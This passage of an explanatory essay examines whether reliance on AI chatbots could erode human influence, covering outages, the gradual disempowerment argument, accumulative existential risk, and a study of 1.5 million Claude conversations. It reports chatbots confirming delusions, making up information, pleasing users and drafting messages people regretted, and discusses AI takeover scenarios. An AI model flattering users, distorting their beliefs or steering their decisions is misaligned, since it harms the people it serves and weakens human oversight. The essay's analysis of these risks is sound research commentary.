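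Outages give less warning than a ban. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied stock trading during ChatGPT outages. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% during eight major outages in 2023, according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, an article from Cheng's university. So some investors were relying on ChatGPT within months of its release. The fall in trading doesn't show that they depended on it, because an investor who waits an hour for the service to return may lose nothing.

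In the same article, Cheng says that fears of a market shutdown when one AI tool fails are unwarranted because big financial institutions use several. Ruth should usually be able to switch tools too, by pasting a tenant's message into Claude if ChatGPT is down. But on 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States alone, though this count doesn't measure how much work people lost.

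Serious disruptions seem to be getting more common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes Ookla's analysis of American complaints about four major AI apps. Ookla, which tracks internet services, counted a day as seriously disrupted when an app drew more than ten times its median daily complaints. There were six such days across the four apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them for Claude. Part of the increase may come from user growth. If Ookla used one median for the whole period, an equally bad outage would be more likely to pass the threshold in 2026 because more people could complain.

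## Could individual dependence add up to a loss of human control?

Some researchers worry that people could gradually, and perhaps permanently, lose most of their influence over what governments and companies do, even while they still vote and shop. Widespread dependence on AI could contribute to this, although nobody has shown that it is doing so. People could also lose influence without depending on AI at all. If Ruth's agency replaces her with an AI agent, she no longer has any say in how the agency treats its tenants, even if she has never used a chatbot.

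### How people could lose influence without giving it up

Many scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a system that suddenly seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
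2. People keep these institutions in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the institutions need their work and thought.
3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
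5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

People get influence from being needed. A government that relies on income tax wants its citizens healthy and educated enough to earn money, and a general needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their money from a resource such as oil and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. If AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, its government might be in a similar position. It could still listen to its citizens, though, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one.

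In this account, people lose control without anyone deciding that they should. Ruth's agency replaces her because its rivals have already cut their costs that way. The local council lets AI handle housing complaints because it can't afford more staff. Each decision makes sense by itself, but a few years later a tenant with a damp bedroom can't find a person with the power to help.

The account rests on a forecast that AI will become a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role. In mid-2026, Americans used generative AI in only about 6% of their working hours, and employers were still paying people for those hours.

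### Where personal dependence comes in

Personal dependence isn't a premise of this argument, but Kulveit and colleagues describe ways it could add to the problem. People who turn to AI for company may have weaker ties to one another. Once most people do something through AI, anyone who opts out may be unable to take part, which resembles the collective trap among students. People may also stop developing skills that they expect AI to make worthless. A student who thinks machines will soon do all translation, for example, has little reason to spend four years learning Japanese.

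Dependence probably matters most when people try to take control back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic way to restore their influence. Suppose the council wants its housing officers to start deciding complaints again after ten years of relying on AI. If the experienced officers have retired and the newer ones have only ever approved the system's recommendations, the council can legally switch it off but has nobody who can do the work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how this could happen when organisations save money by cutting junior posts and so fail to train the people who would have become their experts.

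There is little evidence that individual dependence adds up to a loss of human control. In the persistence experiments, people gave up on problems sooner after using AI for a few minutes, but this doesn't show that a council would become unable to do its job.

### Small harms that weaken a society

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another way gradual harm could end in catastrophe. In the usual view, which she calls decisive, a single event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. In her accumulative view, many smaller harms slowly weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

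Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI assistants help people make decisions and keep them company. Fakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others worse. For example, people who no longer trust the news may ignore a genuine warning during an attack on the power grid.

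Kasirzadeh describes a society that collapses, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe one that could keep running smoothly for a long time without serving people. Individual dependence would make the collapse Kasirzadeh describes more likely by making shocks worse. A week-long chatbot failure would delay some replies if one property manager in twenty couldn't work without it, but if nearly all of them couldn't, thousands of tenants may wait for someone to fix their heating.

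Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. The students in California campaigning for a ban on generative AI in their schools are a small example, as are the three regulators examining how Microsoft sold Copilot. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but neither account fully explains why resistance would keep failing in every country. Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial explanation, that companies and governments that gain from AI could use their growing power to weaken the opposition.

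### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a smaller and more immediate kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

On one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. Likewise, Ruth could depend on a chatbot for ninety emails a day without being disempowered, as long as the emails express what she wants to say.

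A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger version then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | The AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
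| Value judgments | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one scale, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

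The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once, a reaction the researchers summarise in one case as "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues think these figures are too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

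The rates for severe cases could also be too high. The researchers compared Claude's ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level of each other, but that measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate matters a lot. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

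The figures also don't show how many people are affected, because the researchers examined each conversation separately. If someone had one conversation a day and each carried the same 0.076% risk, the chance of at least one severe case in a year would be about 24%. But a few troubled people probably account for many of the cases, which would make the share of users affected much smaller and their situation much worse.

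Conversations in which users seemed more dependent on Claude were also more likely to have the potential for disempowerment. But Claude rated both from the same transcript, and a user who keeps asking "what should I do?" would score higher on both. Part of the link may therefore come from how the researchers defined dependence and disempowerment potential.

### More common, and well liked

To see whether such conversations were becoming more common, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal conversations can't explain all of the increase.

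A change in who leaves ratings might explain a rise in the share of rated conversations that are worrying. Suppose 100 people each rate a conversation in one month. Five of the conversations are worrying, and in another 50 Claude made a basic mistake. If a better model cuts the basic mistakes to 10 and nothing else changes, there are only 60 ratings, and the worrying share rises from 5% to about 8%. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that users may have become more willing to reveal their troubles, but they can't say which is right.

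Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted against their values or judgment. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer.

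Consumer choice is supposed to help keep companies in line, but it can't correct a harmful product that feels helpful. Companies also use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people would prefer. They used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and found that choosing the answers the model favoured made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

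### Electricity and satellite navigation

Almost everyone in a rich country depends on electricity. A week without it would be far harder for them than for ancestors who had coal stoves and oil lamps. Yet few people would go back, and they haven't lost their influence over governments by depending on electricity. This is a good reason to doubt that dependence is dangerous in itself, since relying on a system that works has usually left people better off.

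Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies replaced some kinds of work but left people essential for others. A factory with electric motors still needed workers, who could strike. So the history of electricity shows that people can depend heavily on a technology and keep their influence while institutions need them, but not what would happen if institutions stopped needing them.

Satellite navigation is a closer comparison because it takes over some thinking. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers and found that those with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. Thirteen of them took the tests again three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more. This result is only suggestive because the follow-up group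 was so small. *How is GPS used?* reviews several studies that link dependence on GPS with poorer navigation, and discusses whether people lose skill through lack of practice or whether those who get lost easily use GPS more.

Even if GPS weakens people's sense of direction, they may gain more than they lose. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that people who used GPS for the whole journey to a new place rated their sense of direction lower than those who used it only for a new route to a familiar place. GPS may make it possible for some of them to visit a friend in another town.

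### Cars and the radical monopoly

Cars show how a useful tool can become hard to refuse. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich used "radical monopoly" to describe a type of product becoming the only practical way to meet a basic need. If Coca-Cola is the only soft drink in the shops, it has an ordinary monopoly, because a thirsty person can still drink water. Cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles because they had made walking and cycling impractical ways to get around. Illich argued that cars help create the distances that people then need them to cover.

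AI could do something similar. Ruth's extra sixty flats are one example, and the growing number of job applications may be another. But for most people, AI is far from a radical monopoly. Few people in Los Angeles would give up their cars for a month for $11, but half of American AI users said they would give up AI for a month for about that much or less.

Illich's distinction also helps explain why people can be trapped even when they can switch between suppliers. Switching is a real protection. Most of the programmers who lost Claude Fable 5 soon moved to another model, and a company that raises its prices or gives bad advice can lose customers to its rivals. But a choice between a Ford and a Chevrolet doesn't help someone who wants to walk to work. Switching also does little good if all the chatbots have the same fault, for instance because their makers all trained them to please users.

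### When the tool gives advice

Someone who can't get to work without a car still decides where to work, and can vote for a new railway. Satellite navigation chooses the route, but the driver chooses the destination and soon finds out if the road is closed. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner is asking for help deciding what to aim for, and may never find out whether the advice was good. A chatbot can also influence what people think about chatbots, including whether they support alternatives.

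*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) builds on Illich's work to argue that AI can increase people's autonomy when they use it as a tool, but not when it acts as an agent that makes decisions for them. This distinction is less clear in practice. An agent that books a boiler repair makes a decision that Ruth is glad not to have to make. In the Claude study, the messages people regretted were written by an ordinary chatbot, and people sent them themselves.

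Advice can also have effects that are invisible in any one conversation. *Convivial Conversational Agents* (2025) raises this possibility about AI that uses language in human-like ways. Suppose 200 property managers each have to settle a doubtful claim on a tenant's deposit. On their own, some would favour the tenant and others the landlord. If they all send letters drafted by a chatbot that slightly favours landlords in unclear cases, tenants could lose nearly all 200 claims, though each manager would see only one reasonable letter.

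This is the most plausible way for individual reliance to change how institutions behave. In a similar argument, Sharma and colleagues expect that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams could win by working faster, even if their output reflects human values less well, and a growing share of important work would then drift away from what people want. No study has yet measured whether this is happening.

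### Would people let it happen?

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that everyone losing power is unlikely. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still receive income from the companies and machines they owned, and they could tax anything that AI systems earned. According to the post, it is much more likely that a few owners and officials would end up with nearly all the power, or that AI systems with the wrong goals would cause a catastrophe. The post's rough guess is that everyone losing power to AI that does what its makers intend is about ten times less likely.

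That may be right, but Ruth would lose her influence whether it went to machines or to a few dozen people. Owning shares is also a weaker protection than being needed at work. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends relies on the state to protect her property. The state has less reason to protect it if it no longer needs her for anything.

The post also argues that handing decisions to AI could benefit people if the AI serves their interests better than flawed human leaders do. This is a serious point, and Ruth already accepts a small version of it when she lets a chatbot make her replies calmer. But people would need some way to tell whether the AI was still serving them, and their own satisfaction may not be a reliable sign, since the users who adopted false beliefs seemed happy with the conversations that led to them.

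*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a simpler objection, that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. They will, unless someone takes those rights away, but the rights might come to matter less. The British government still acts in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide what it does. Voters could end up in a similar position if their representatives relied on AI to write laws, explain them and report on how well they were working.

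A slow change should give people time to respond. The Alignment Forum post suggests leaving much of the work until the problems are easier to see, when better AI could also help solve them. That is reasonable for problems that people can still reverse later, but riskier when an organisation is losing the staff who know how to work without AI, because training their replacements could take years.

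Evidence about individuals can't settle whether humans are losing control. Even if a million people took bad advice about their relationships, it wouldn't follow that parliaments had stopped listening to voters. Kulveit and colleagues avoid this objection because their argument is about institutions' incentives, but it has little direct evidence behind it. Researchers could look for some by comparing councils that use AI to decide housing complaints with similar councils that don't. They could check whether residents who appeal are as likely to get a decision changed, and whether staff can still decide cases when the system is switched off.
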